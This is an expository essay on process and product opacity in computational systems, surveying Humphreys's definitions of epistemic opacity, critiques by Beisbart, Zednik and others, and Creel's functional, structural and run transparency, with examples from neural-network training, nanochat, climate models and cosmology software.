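# Process opacity and product opacity in computational systems

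## Design, training and use: what can be opaque in a computational system

In the philosophy of computing, opacity is an agent's lack of knowledge or understanding of a computational system, and transparency is the absence of opacity. Philosophers of science took up the topic because of computer simulation. They most often cite Paul Humphreys's 2009 definition, which counts a process as opaque to a person who does not know all the elements of it that bear on knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013, revised February 2026), philosophers and practitioners now accept that simulations are opaque. Much of the recent debate concerns machine learning.

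A person can fail to understand a system in two ways. She may not know how its makers arrived at it, whether that means the steps they took, their reasons, or how those steps led to the result. This is process opacity. Or she may be able to inspect every part of the finished system and still not know how it works, which is product opacity. These labels are convenient but not an established pair, and philosophers who write on the subject use other names. One kind of opacity can occur without the other. A clockmaker can take apart an unsigned old clock and see exactly how it keeps time while knowing nothing about who built it or why they chose that mechanism.

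### Algorithms, programs and runs

In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Greif repeats the textbook definition of an algorithm as a finite sequence of unambiguous steps for calculating something. A simple example is insertion sort, which puts numbers in order by going through a list from left to right and moving each number leftwards past every larger one. Given 5, 2, 4, it first moves the 2 past the 5 to get 2, 5, 4. Then it moves the 4 past the 5 to get 2, 4, 5.

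That description mentions no programming language and no machine. The philosopher Kathleen Creel treats an algorithm as an abstract mathematical object and a program as one instantiation of it (Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*). If one programmer writes insertion sort in Python and another writes it in C, the two programs may have almost no lines in common. A run is a single execution of a program on one machine with one list. Creel's three forms of transparency correspond to these three levels.

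The levels matter even for something this small. Suppose the numbers 10 and 9 reach the program as text. Programming languages commonly compare text character by character, and 1 comes before 9, so the run puts 10 ahead of 9. The algorithm is sound and the code carries it out correctly, so finding the fault requires looking at the data in that run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in scientific simulation, the machine, the language and the compiler (the software that translates a program into machine instructions) can each change the result too.

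Insertion sort is about as transparent as a computation can be. After each step, the numbers handled so far are in order, so after the last step the whole list is sorted. Anyone who understands this knows what the program will do with lists it has never been run on.

### Neural networks

For many tasks, such as telling cats from dogs in photographs, nobody knows a rule that a programmer could write down. Researchers instead have a computer search for one, and a neural network is the kind of function among which they most often search. Its units, called neurons, do very little. Each takes some numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function σ:

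output = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Neurons sit in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The layout of the network, or its architecture, determines a family of functions, and each setting of the weights specifies one of them. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) describe the search for that function in supervised learning, where every training example comes with its right answer. A loss function measures how far a prediction is from the answer, often by squaring the difference. Training aims to make the average loss over the examples small, usually by gradient descent. The computer works out in which direction a slight change to each weight would lower the loss, moves all the weights a little that way, and repeats.

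A network with a single weight, w, is enough to show the arithmetic of training. The network predicts w times x, its only example is x = 2 with the right answer 6, and w starts at 1. The prediction is 2 and the loss is (6 − 2)² = 16. The slope of the loss is −16, so the loss falls as w rises. With a step size, or learning rate, of 0.1, the new weight is 1 + 0.1 × 16 = 2.6. The prediction is now 5.2 and the loss is 0.64. One more step takes the weight to 2.92, close to the correct value of 3. With a learning rate of 0.3, the first step would overshoot to 5.8, the loss would rise to about 31, and every later step would move the weight further from 3.

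Hyperparameters are settings that researchers fix before training and that gradient descent does not adjust. They include the learning rate, the architecture, the number of examples per step (the batch size) and the method for choosing the starting weights. After training, researchers test the network on examples they held back. Stein and Raidl write that if the network does badly, researchers adjust the hyperparameters and train again.

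In the one-weight case, a person can follow every step and say what the final weight means, namely that the network multiplies by roughly three. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has about 1.6 billion weights, and no one has a similar explanation for most of them.

### Three stages, each with a process and a product

A system built this way comes about in stages.

| Stage | Process | Product |
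|---|---|---|
| Design | Researchers make choices, run experiments and write code | The learning procedure: algorithm, code, data and settings |
| Training | A computer carries out the learning procedure | The trained network: fixed weights and the function they compute |
| Use | A computer applies the trained network to new inputs | Outputs, such as a label or a sentence |

Insertion sort has no training stage. Somebody writes the algorithm, and then computers run it. In machine learning, design produces a training procedure, and training produces the model that people use. Each stage's product drives the process of the next stage, so the words "process" and "product" mean little unless one specifies the stage.

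To someone who cannot tell how a trained network works, the network is an opaque product of training. When the network is used, the same ignorance concerns a process, namely how the network gets from a question to an answer. Greif points out that Humphreys's definition applies to processes rather than to systems, so anyone who wants to apply it to a network has to pick the process first. The word "algorithm" is ambiguous for a similar reason. Creel observes that a machine learning system contains at least two algorithms, the one that guides the learning and the one that the system learns. People who call "the algorithm" opaque often don't specify which they mean.

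The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published all the code for *nanochat* (Karpathy, 2025), a small system for building a chatbot from scratch that illustrates this chain. The chatbot is a large language model, a network that produces text piece by piece.

The program's design stage has left a partial record. Karpathy arranged the code around one setting, the number of layers, from which the program calculates the width of the network, the learning rate adjustments, the length of training and the other hyperparameters. He also keeps a table of the fastest times for training a model to match GPT-2 on a standard set of tests. At the end of January 2026 the time was 3.04 hours. Two more layers and lower-precision arithmetic reduced it to 2.91, a larger batch size to 2.76, and a different dataset in March to 2.02. To find such gains, Karpathy changes something, retrains a small 12-layer model for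 about five minutes and checks whether the change helped, so the design stage itself includes many small training runs. The table records what changed and how much time it saved, but not why the new dataset works so much better.

Training takes about two hours on a machine with eight high-end graphics processors and costs roughly $48, compared with about $43,000 for the original GPT-2. One script starts the whole sequence. Karpathy estimates that training takes 4 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. A person checking one operation every second would need more than a trillion years to check them all. Training produces a set of weights. In the last stage, a user opens a web page and asks the model why the sky is blue, a conversation Karpathy compares to talking with a kindergartener.

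Whether *nanochat* is transparent depends on the stage. A competent programmer can read the learning procedure, which Karpathy kept short for that purpose. She can also store any intermediate state of the training run and print every weight at the end. But she cannot tell from the printout why the model gives a wrong answer about the sky.

The borders between the stages can shift. Scientists who used machine learning once chose by hand which features of their data a model should use, a job called feature engineering. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) describes a trend towards leaving that job to an optimisation procedure like the one that sets the weights. Choosing features then moves from design to training, and the reasons a scientist might have given for her choice are lost.

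### Opacity that full access does not cure

If a company keeps a network private, nobody outside the company can inspect it. This kind of opacity has little philosophical interest, because releasing the files would end it. In an influential 2016 article, Jenna Burrell distinguished three forms of opacity. The first is deliberate secrecy by companies or states. The second is technical illiteracy, which affects people who cannot read code. The third comes from machine learning at scale, and Burrell attributed it to a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in a very large number of dimensions and the way people reason and find meaning.

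Burrell wanted the division because each form calls for a different remedy, a point that *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) applies to AI governance. Disclosure rules can address secrecy, and teaching or hiring someone who reads code can address illiteracy. Neither remedy helps an engineer who already has the code, the data and the weights. Creel therefore sets aside secrecy and lack of skill and considers only the opacity that affects skilled and knowledgeable people. Stein and Raidl similarly argue that lack of access cannot fully explain opacity in training, because a network's designers have full access to the learning process and may still not understand how the network learns. *nanochat* is a useful test case because nothing about it is secret.

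The border between illiteracy and scale is a little blurred. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes people who are competent to understand a model in principle but cannot do so in practice because it has too many weights and connections. It would be odd to call them illiterate. Their case seems to belong with scale, though scale also depends partly on people's abilities. Greif argues more generally that opacity is relative to agents, since it depends on what an agent already knows, what it wants to find out, and how much information agents of its kind can process. Humphreys allowed for a kind of science that AI systems could follow and human beings could not. A claim that a system is opaque should therefore specify to whom, and the hard cases are systems that are opaque even to skilled people who have all the relevant information.

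Full access to a trained network means having its weights, its architecture, and a computer to run them on. It is harder to say what full access to a design process would include. The code, its past versions, and logs of experiments may survive, but a reason that a designer never wrote down may exist only in her memory or may be lost.

Apart from opacity caused by secrecy or lack of skill, which kinds does deep learning (machine learning with many-layered networks) already have when people do the designing, and which kinds are new when AI systems do it?

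The second question is now a practical one. In *autoresearch*, a sequel to his chatbot project, Karpathy (2026) gives the design stage to an AI agent. The agent edits the one file that holds the architecture, the optimiser and the hyperparameters, trains the network for five minutes, keeps the change if the network predicts held-back text better, and starts again. It runs about a hundred experiments overnight. A person writes the instructions in plain English and reads the log in the morning. Large companies are moving the same way. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that people used to drive every step of AI development and that the company now delegates a growing share of it to AI. By May 2026 its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its production systems, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. At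 Google DeepMind, AI systems help scientists to design, train and debug their successors, and the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, calls this a major factor in its recent gains (The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026)).

It is unclear how much understanding people lose through such a change. The file that Karpathy's agent edits is still ordinary code, and he limited the agent to that file partly so that people could review its changes. Yet he also asks contributors to *nanochat* to declare any part with a substantial contribution from a language model that they did not write or do not fully understand, which suggests that people do not always understand readable code. A sceptic could reply that this matters little, because the trained network is unreadable whoever designed its training procedure.

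## Humphreys's definition of epistemic opacity and its revisions

Whether the sceptic is right depends partly on what opacity is, and most philosophers who try to define it start from Paul Humphreys. *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart 2021) traces philosophers' preoccupation with the topic back to his work. Humphreys wrote about computer simulation, in which a program traces how a system such as the atmosphere changes over time by solving equations approximately. In *Extending Ourselves* (2004), he called the relation between the first and last states of many simulations epistemically opaque (epistemic means having to do with knowledge) because nobody can directly examine and check most of what happens in between. The book also describes the opposite condition, transparency. As Greif reports it, a process is transparent to someone who can break it up, from input to output, into steps that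 are methodologically acceptable both individually and together.

Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, turned this description into two definitions. (Philosophers usually cite the article by its print date, 2009.) In the weaker sense, "a process is epistemically opaque relative to a cognitive agent X at time t" exactly when that agent "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". In the stronger sense, a process is "essentially epistemically opaque to X" exactly when the nature of X makes it impossible for X to know all of them. If E is the set of relevant elements, the two conditions are:

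- Opaque to X at t: there is at least one element of E that X does not know at t.
- Essentially opaque to X: X, being the kind of agent it is, could not know every element of E.

The 2004 description required most steps to be inaccessible. Under the weaker 2009 definition, one unknown element is enough to make a process opaque, so many processes are opaque to almost everyone. The stronger definition requires that a person be unable to know all the elements together, even if they could know any one of them.

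### The definition, clause by clause

Both definitions are about a process, and different processes can lead from the same equations to the same answer. A double pendulum is one pendulum hanging from the end of another. Physicists can write down its equations but have to solve them numerically. A computer starts from the present angles and speeds, calculates where the two arms will be a tiny moment later, and repeats this many thousands of times. The philosophers Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss had argued that an equation's relation to the world is the same whether the equation can only be solved numerically or mathematicians later find functions that solve it exactly. Humphreys disagreed, replying that an exact solution would remove the opacity of the relation between the model and its application. The step-by-step calculation would be no easier to follow, but people would also have a transparent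 process that gives the same answer.

The agent X can be a person, a team or a machine. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem of algebra, is spread over several hundred articles by about a hundred authors. Hardly anyone knows every step, so in the weaker sense the proof is opaque to nearly every mathematician. It may not be opaque to the community of mathematicians, if a community can know things, and a patient reader with enough years might get through all of it. Humphreys saw a parallel between such divided work and simulation, but held that the opacity has very different sources in the two cases. One difference is that the mathematician who wrote each part of the proof understood it at the time, whereas nobody ever looks at most of the steps in a simulation.

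Suppose an AI system can follow a process from beginning to end, but no human can because it requires keeping a million conditions in mind at once. The process is then essentially opaque to people and transparent to the AI system. Both can be true because opacity is a relation, like being too heavy to lift. The definition does assume that an AI system can know things. According to the philosopher Emanuele Ratti in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Humphreys later sketched a notion of "machine knowledge". But the AI system's knowledge does not by itself make the process less opaque to people.

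Philosophers often call simulations opaque without specifying an agent. Beisbart suggests reading this as "opaque to a human being, or to a scientist, of average ability". He adds that average ability doesn't need an exact definition, because simulations turn out to be opaque however one defines it.

Only the weaker definition includes a time. What a person knows can change from one week to the next, while Humphreys's readers generally take a person's nature to be fixed. *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (Schliesser 2026) gives time a more practical role. It defines a process as opaque if the person who has to make a decision cannot survey the steps before the decision is due. For example, accounts that an auditor could check by Christmas are opaque to her in this sense if she has to sign them on Friday.

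Humphreys says only that the epistemically relevant elements depend on the kind of process. One mathematician may count a step in a proof as part of the justification, and another may find it too trivial to mention. Suppose a computer adds the whole numbers from 1 to a billion, one after another. Anyone who knows that the numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2 can get the total, 500,000,000,500,000,000, without doing the additions. The individual additions matter to an engineer checking whether the machine works properly, but hardly matter to someone who only wants the total.

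No formula shortens the task of adding up a billion unrelated payments in a bank's ledger. Checking one addition per second for eight hours a day would take a person about 95 years, so the sum seems essentially opaque to any one person, even though each step is easy to check. But a hundred people could check it in about a year. Humphreys had harder cases in mind, since he wrote that in practice no person or group can reproduce the computations in most simulations. The training run of Karpathy's *nanochat*, with its 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, is such a case. If everyone alive checked one operation per second without a break, they would need about 150 years.

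The ledger case also leaves unclear what belongs to "the nature of X". Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, takes Humphreys to mean practical impossibility, which depends on an agent's limited time, money and computing power. Greif similarly reads the phrase as referring to real-world constraints the agent cannot realistically escape. Humphreys's text supports this reading, because he dismissed talk of a computer that could calculate every state "in no time at all" as a philosophical fantasy. But money and computing power are not part of anyone's nature in the ordinary sense, and a research grant can increase both, so the border between the two kinds of opacity is less sharp than the definitions suggest.

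### The anthropocentric predicament

Humphreys used the definitions to argue against Frigg and Reiss, who had claimed that simulations raise few if any new philosophical problems. He argued that philosophers had nearly always treated science as something people carry out and understand, and that computational science moves them away from that central role. A growing number of fields, he wrote, now have non-human authorities superior to any person. He used the term "anthropocentric predicament" for the problem of how people can understand and evaluate scientific methods that exceed their own abilities. He placed the turning point in the mid-1940s, when scientists first ran Monte Carlo methods (calculations that use repeated random sampling) on electronic computers. Before then, he argued, theoretical science could not automate the route from theory to application so thoroughly that parts of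 that route became completely inaccessible to people.

The predicament depends on how much of the science machines do. In what Humphreys called the hybrid scenario, machines do at least part of it and people have to deal with the results. Scientists must balance computational requirements against what people can take in, for instance by turning columns of numbers into an animation. In the automated scenario, machines do all of the science and one can ignore human abilities. Humphreys found the automated scenario more philosophically interesting, but he expected the hybrid one to last for the near term and restricted his article to it. By his criterion, Karpathy's overnight *autoresearch* loop is still hybrid, because a person writes the instructions and reads the log.

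### Which elements are relevant?

Beisbart first objects that the definition is unclear. Knowing an element of a process might mean knowing that it exists, what it does, what goes in and comes out, or that its result is correct. There are also many ways to divide a computation into elements. His example is HadCM3, a British Met Office climate model, which in one application predicted a 0.44-metre rise in global average sea level between 1990 and 2100. The model advances half an hour at a time, so simulating those 110 years takes about 1.9 million steps, each containing a great many additions and multiplications.

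Beisbart argues that a simulation, the standard example of epistemic opacity, might not be opaque by Humphreys's definition, whether its elements are taken to be large or small. Large elements, such as the approximate solution of the equations for a given date, are clearly relevant, but there are few enough of them that a scientist can know how they came out. If the elements are as small as single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant, since people use instruments without knowing much about their insides.

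Durán and Formanek, in *Grounds for Trust* (2018), offer a revision that avoids the dilemma. They treat a simulation as an argument. Its premises are the model's assumptions and the starting conditions, its conclusion describes a later state, and the computation should show that the conclusion follows. The relevant elements are the steps of this justification, and the process is opaque to an agent who lacks access to them and cannot survey them all. The idea of surveying comes from Thomas Tymoczko, who called a mathematical proof surveyable if mathematicians can check it definitively by hand. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough for any map if neighbouring countries must differ. Its 1976 proof is not surveyable, because a computer had to check more than a thousand configurations. With this revision it no longer matters how one divides up the climate simulation, because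 no division makes the whole simulation checkable by hand.

Beisbart grants that the revision is clearer, but he finds it familiar and narrow. It is familiar because simulation scientists already use the term "verification" for showing that a program solves its equations correctly. They cannot do this by hand, so they test the program on problems with known answers. He considers the revision narrow because being unable to check a result is only one way people can fail to understand a simulation.

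The best reply is probably that the narrowness suits the purpose. Durán and Formanek want to know what entitles scientists to trust a simulation, and for that they need an account of what scientists cannot check. Their own answer, computational reliabilism, appeals to the reliability of the process. A scientist can have good reason to accept the figure of 0.44 metres without understanding why it isn't 0.32. The words "by hand" are harder to defend. Paul Teller objected to Tymoczko that Appel and Haken did survey all the configurations in their proof of the four-colour theorem, with a computer's help. If that counts as surveying, what people can survey depends on which tools they may use.

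Zednik instead makes relevance depend on a person's job. For him an element is relevant if the agent can cite it to explain another element or the system's output. He takes the example of a program that estimates how risky it would be for a bank to lend to an applicant. The teller who enters the data needs to know that the date of birth goes in with the year first. The employee who decides on the loan needs to know that an output of 0.794 means a relatively high risk. A regulator needs to find out whether the program has linked foreign birthplaces to risk, and an engineer who has to remove the link needs to know which variables inside the program carry it. Zednik matches these needs to questions that the vision scientist David Marr asked about the brain: what a system does, why it does it, how, and where. For the regulator and the applicant, he argues, transparency is mostly a matter of looking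 out at the world from which the program learned, rather than looking inside. (Creel sorts the missing knowledge differently, by whether it concerns the algorithm, the code or the run.)

Beisbart argues against tying relevance to an agent's own projects, because a process would then stop being opaque to someone as soon as she stopped caring about it. Zednik can answer that a job sets requirements whether or not the person doing it cares, and a teller who doesn't care about date formats will still enter wrong dates. But his account oddly implies that if nobody's job required knowing how the program calculates risk, its inner workings would not count as opaque to anyone, however little people understood them.

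### Knowing every step without understanding

Beisbart's main objection is that someone could know every step of a simulation and still not understand its result. He imagines a super-scientist called Susan who knows all the relevant details of a simulation's computations and has checked every one. She knows that a variable v is larger than 1 at some step, and that one step earlier v was larger than 0.8 and two other variables were each larger than 0.1. She may still not grasp that v is now above 1 because of those earlier values, or be able to say what would have happened if one of the computations had gone wrong. The simulation isn't opaque to her under either Humphreys's definition or Durán and Formanek's, even though she doesn't understand why it came out as it did.

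Humphreys was aware of a similar difficulty. He quoted the physicist Steven Weinberg, who remarked that a computer able to follow every molecule in a glass of water would produce only a mountain of tape, and asked how anyone would recognise turbulence or temperature in it. A defender of Humphreys could therefore say that the connections between the steps are also epistemically relevant elements, and that Susan does not yet know them. The definition is loose enough to allow this reading, but whether a process is opaque then depends mostly on what "epistemically relevant" means, which Humphreys never explained.

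The weaker definition also seems too broad. It makes insertion sort, run on three numbers, opaque to anyone who has never looked at it. Beisbart objects that opacity can explain a person's ignorance only if something hinders her from knowing. He therefore returns to the everyday meaning of the word and defines opacity as a tendency to resist knowledge and understanding. For him, a particular use of a method is opaque to the extent that average scientists who have set the method up and just applied it for the first time find it difficult to know and understand why the outcome arose. The method as a whole is opaque to the extent that its typical uses are.

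Beisbart separates knowing why from understanding why, and the first is often not too hard. A climate scientist knows why HadCM3 gave 0.44 metres if she knows the starting state and the model's equations, and knows that the program solves them well enough. For understanding, he draws on the philosopher Alison Hills's account, which requires the ability to reason about similar cases. The scientist would have to be able to say how far the sea would rise if the model treated clouds differently, or what would have to change for the answer to be 0.32 metres. She could try to work this out from the climate equations, the individual computations or the computer's electronics, but all three are extremely difficult.

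One might object that she can find out by changing the cloud assumptions and running the program again, as climate scientists do. Beisbart replies that opacity requires only difficulty, and another run can take a long time. A low-resolution version of HadCM3 took about four hours on one processor to simulate a month, so simulating 110 years would take 220 days. The philosopher Johannes Lenhard suggests that scientists develop a feel for a model by running it many times and watching the results. Beisbart answers that this takes even more runs, and that they usually learn only whether a quantity will go up or down, not by how much.

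The first reply makes opacity depend on how long a simulation takes to run. If a run took one second, the scientist could answer most questions about similar cases by trying them out, and Beisbart would have less reason to call the simulation opaque, even though she might still have no idea why the results came out as they did. Beisbart considers ruling out the computer's help, on the ground that opacity concerns how human beings relate to simulations, so the computer running the simulation should not also count as part of the agent. But he leaves open whether a person and her computer can together count as the agent.

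Another objection is that the everyday meaning of "opaque" has no bearing on how science works. Beisbart answers that writers who give the word a special sense tend to slide back to the ordinary one. For example, simulations often need experts from several fields, none of whom understands the whole, and Cyrille Imbert counts this as a kind of opacity. Beisbart's broader definition covers this case, even though the difficulty does not come from having too many steps. But his definition applies only to human scientists, so unlike Humphreys's, it cannot describe a process that is opaque to people and transparent to an AI system.

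### Opacity in degrees

In Beisbart's account, opacity comes in degrees. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that Humphreys's definitions allow for this too, despite their yes-or-no form. A process becomes less opaque to an agent who learns more about it. At any one moment, two agents can know different amounts about the same process, and one agent can find some processes more opaque than others. In San Pedro's reading, essential opacity adds a lower limit, set by the agent's nature, on how opaque the process can be to her.

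He illustrates the idea with a simple pendulum. If θ is its angle from the vertical, L its length and g the acceleration due to gravity, it obeys the equation

d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0

San Pedro treats this as an equation that a computer has to solve numerically, so the process is opaque. But for small angles, sin θ is almost equal to θ. At 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, sin θ is 0.0998. (At 1 radian it is 0.84, and the approximation is poor.) Putting θ in place of sin θ makes the equation solvable by standard methods, and for a pendulum released from rest at angle θ₀ the solution is

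θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) · t)

A student can use this formula to find the angle at any moment without calculating the earlier ones. San Pedro concludes that expert knowledge can reduce a simulation's opacity and occasionally remove it, so simulations need not be opaque. Mathematicians can solve the full equation exactly with elliptic functions, which they developed in the nineteenth century, so his claim that standard methods cannot solve it needs qualifying. Whether an equation counts as solvable depends partly on which functions people are used to.

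San Pedro himself raises the objection that working out a formula is no longer a computer simulation. He replies that simulation in a broader sense includes choosing a model, simplifying it and interpreting the results. He takes more seriously the worry that the opacity has only moved, because an expert's judgement that a simplification is harmless may itself be hard to inspect. The simplification can also make the model less certain. This is a small problem for a pendulum, because anyone can compare sin θ with θ, but it could be a large one for a climate model with hundreds of such simplifications.

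In this example, however, people have replaced one process with another, as with an exact solution for the double pendulum, so it does not quite show a process becoming less opaque. Here the new process works only for small swings. It is also hard to say what degrees of opacity would measure, a question that San Pedro sets aside. The share of steps that someone knows is a poor guide, because an auditor who has checked all but one of the ledger's billion additions can still have a total that is wrong by any amount.

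### Opacity that a better agent would not cure

Humphreys and the critics discussed so far explain opacity at least partly by what agents cannot do. Alvarado (2021) argues in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that agents' limitations cannot explain some of the opacity in simulations and machine learning, because it neither arises from those limitations nor changes when they do. He calls such opacity agent-neutral or agent-independent.

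Lost information would be a simple example. Suppose that a program adds two whole numbers, stores the total, 7, and discards the numbers. Nobody can tell from the 7 whether they were 3 and 4 or 2 and 5. The addition is still opaque only to some people, since an observer who watched it happen knows the numbers, and this fits Greif's view that opacity is relative to agents. But Alvarado's point about explanation still holds, because the opacity is due to what the program keeps. Removing it would require changing the program, since training the readers or replacing them with cleverer ones would not recover the numbers.

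### Machine learning and representational opacity

Humphreys wrote his definitions for simulations. In *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?*, Beisbart (2026) examines how well they fit machine learning. He begins with a few statements about opacity by scientists and other commentators. All of them describe something that scientists find difficult, such as predicting accurately what a model will do. Beisbart compares these difficulties to symptoms and asks whether opacity in Humphreys's sense is the right diagnosis.

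Beisbart argues that Humphreys's definition applies to some forms of machine learning, and that opacity of this kind causes some of the difficulties. Another cause is that researchers lack informative higher-level descriptions of their models, which is a different problem from having too many steps. Nobody can follow all the molecules in a tank of gas, but an engineer who knows the temperature and pressure usually doesn't need to. No one has found equally useful quantities for describing a large network. Beisbart sees two ways to clarify the terminology. Philosophers could use "opacity" as an umbrella term for all the difficulties, or reserve it for one problem that does much to explain them. A few statements are enough to show that the difficulties vary, but not how common each one is.

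Meanwhile, Alvarado and Humphreys (2017), in *Big Data, Thick Mediation, and Representational Opacity*, put forward a second notion of opacity that went beyond counting steps. (This is Rafael Alvarado, not the Ramón Alvarado who wrote about agent-independent opacity.) A representation is opaque, in their sense, if people cannot scrutinise, analyse, interpret and understand the states of a system in the form it presents them, or if they cannot do so with the rules that lead from one state to the next.

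As Ratti explains, Humphreys later applied the notion to deep neural networks. In a traditional scientific model, most symbols each stand for one thing, as L stands for the length of the pendulum. A deep network's representations are distributed, meaning that many neurons together represent a feature and each neuron helps represent many features. They are also implicit, meaning that someone would have to infer what they refer to, and often nobody knows how. Humphreys thought some might refer to aspects of the world for which people have no concepts. In Ratti's reading, this possibility threatens the hybrid scenario, which works only if scientists can translate what the machine does into their own terms.

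Beisbart's 2021 article gives a counterexample to the idea that opacity is always a matter of representation. In John Conway's program the Game of Life, the cells of a grid live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. Anyone can understand the states and the rules, but how a pattern arises after many rounds is very hard to understand. So a simulation can be opaque even though its representations are clear, and the 2017 notion cannot simply replace the earlier one.

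Ratti disputes Humphreys's pessimism about opaque representations, arguing that they hinder some scientific goals but not others. To explain how a cancer develops, a biologist would need to match parts of the network to genes and biological processes, which she cannot do. She can still use the network to sort tumours into types, because she can compare its classes with clinical and laboratory measurements. Ratti adds that human values shape the system, since people choose the data and decide what counts as good performance. This point concerns control more than understanding. A researcher who decides that a missed tumour is worse than a false alarm will get a different network, but she won't learn from that decision what its neurons represent.

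### From a process to a finished network

Humphreys's two definitions cover only processes, so they do not apply as they stand to a trained network, which can be stored on a disk without running. San Pedro makes the same point about algorithms and equations. On these definitions, only a process that involves them can be opaque. Humphreys considered it a category mistake to call a file of code a simulation, because the code produces one only while it is running.

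Authors who write about machine learning often pass over this. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* points out that nobody can monitor how training adjusts so many weights, and that the final model is not easy to inspect either. It concludes that machine learning models have a high degree of epistemic opacity, and quotes Humphreys's definition of an opaque process. Zednik quotes the same definition but replaces Humphreys's word "process" with "system" in square brackets.

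The shortcut is harmless if the author specifies the process and its relevant elements. The process might be the training run, whose elements might be the successive changes to the weights. It might also be the use of the network on a particular input, whose elements might be single multiplications or the features that groups of neurons represent. Whether the network counts as opaque can depend on this choice, even for the one-weight network from the introduction. Someone who receives only the final weight, 2.92, can follow everything the network does with a new number, since it just multiplies the number by 2.92. But she does not know that the weight started at 1 and passed through 2.6. To her, the use of the network is transparent and its training is opaque, so she cannot say whether "the network" is opaque without specifying which process she means.

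## Creel's functional, structural and run transparency

In *Extending Ourselves*, Humphreys wrote that when scientists cannot get rid of opacity, they should stop insisting on transparency and improve their models by trial and error. Creel thinks this gives up too soon. People need transparency to explain results and to find artifacts, by which she means behaviour that a system's designers did not expect or want. At the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, software discards all but 100 of the 600 million collisions detected each second. Physicists there have considered using deep learning to do this. Some called the change a nightmare because they want to be able to check why the software discards a collision.

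Creel divides transparency into separate pieces of knowledge, so that people can look for the piece they need:

- Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out, that is, the high-level rules by which it turns inputs into outputs.
- Structural transparency is knowing how the code realises that algorithm.
- Run transparency is knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the input data.

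Creel sometimes describes transparency in terms of what somebody knows and sometimes in terms of what it is possible to know. If transparency requires actual knowledge, even the simplest program is opaque until somebody reads it, an objection Beisbart also raised to Humphreys's weaker definition. Creel is interested only in opacity that troubles skilled people, so a definition based on what such people can find out suits her purpose better.

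### Functional transparency: evolved programs and kludges

Programmers usually choose an algorithm and then write code for it, so they know which algorithm the program carries out. In genetic programming, the programmer instead sets a task and a way of scoring attempts, and the computer assembles many programs from small pieces. It runs them all, keeps the best, swaps pieces between them, changes other pieces at random, and repeats. Creel points out that the winning program is often long and unintuitive, and that people may know what class of algorithm it belongs to without knowing the algorithm itself. If the task were to double a number, the computer might arrive at x × x ÷ x + x, which gives the right answer for every number except 0, because it divides by x. A person can spot this problem in such a short formula, but probably not in one with thousands of terms.

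Programs that people write can be functionally opaque too. Creel uses the example of climate models, which she takes from *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism* (Lenhard and Winsberg 2010). A global climate model joins sub-models of the atmosphere, the oceans, ice, clouds and vegetation. When a new sub-model does not work properly with the rest, programmers may add a kludge, a local fix that makes the whole model run but has no basis in theory. In *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity*, Lenhard (2016) compares a kludge to the necktie a family friend used to tie up his car's broken exhaust pipe.

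Lenhard also describes a laboratory where chemical engineers were simulating an absorption column, a large steel structure in which reactions take place under controlled conditions. Their simulation included commercial software that people in the field knew to be poor, and whose code the engineers could not see. They changed their own code until the simulation gave the expected results in known cases. These changes had no theoretical basis and served only to compensate for errors in the commercial software.

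Creel holds that kludges may alter a program's algorithm. Suppose a climate model's published equations describe how clouds form, but a programmer capped the humidity to stop the program from crashing. In very humid conditions the cap applies, and the program follows a rule that isn't in the equations. A scientist who knows only the equations is then wrong about which algorithm the program carries out.

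### Structural transparency: silent errors in cosmology software

For Creel, structural transparency requires understanding how the code as written brings about the result, which takes more than the ability to read code. A programmer who knows the algorithm can still misjudge her code. Suppose a C program is meant to average two whole numbers by adding them and dividing by 2. C drops the fraction when it divides one whole number by another, so the average of 3 and 4 comes out as 3, without any warning. Creel describes a similar risk with Python's ready-made functions for integration (roughly, finding the area under a curve). They accept many types of data and return a number even when they are not doing the calculation the programmer intended.

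Creel's scientific case is the Dark Energy Survey, which maps galaxies to find out why the expansion of the universe is speeding up. According to her, the scientists implemented the same model with two standard cosmology packages, CLASS (written in C) and CAMB (written in Fortran). By comparing the results, they found coding errors and differences in integration accuracy. She adds that cosmologists had not known about the integration errors.

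The scientists' own account is slightly different. In *Dark Energy Survey Year 1 Results*, Krause, Eifler and colleagues (2017) compared two pipelines that they had built on other software, the frameworks CosmoSIS and CosmoLike. They found the coding errors through that comparison, so the errors are not good evidence that CLASS or CAMB, on which many other cosmologists relied, contained hidden mistakes. The errors do support Creel's more general point, because the people who made them were experts who knew exactly which model they wanted to compute. After the corrections, the pipelines differed by far less than the statistical error in the survey's data. Krause and colleagues concluded that analyses this complex need independently written programs. Such a comparison can reveal a mistake without anyone understanding the code, unless both teams made the same one.

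### Run transparency: cosmic rays and arrest records

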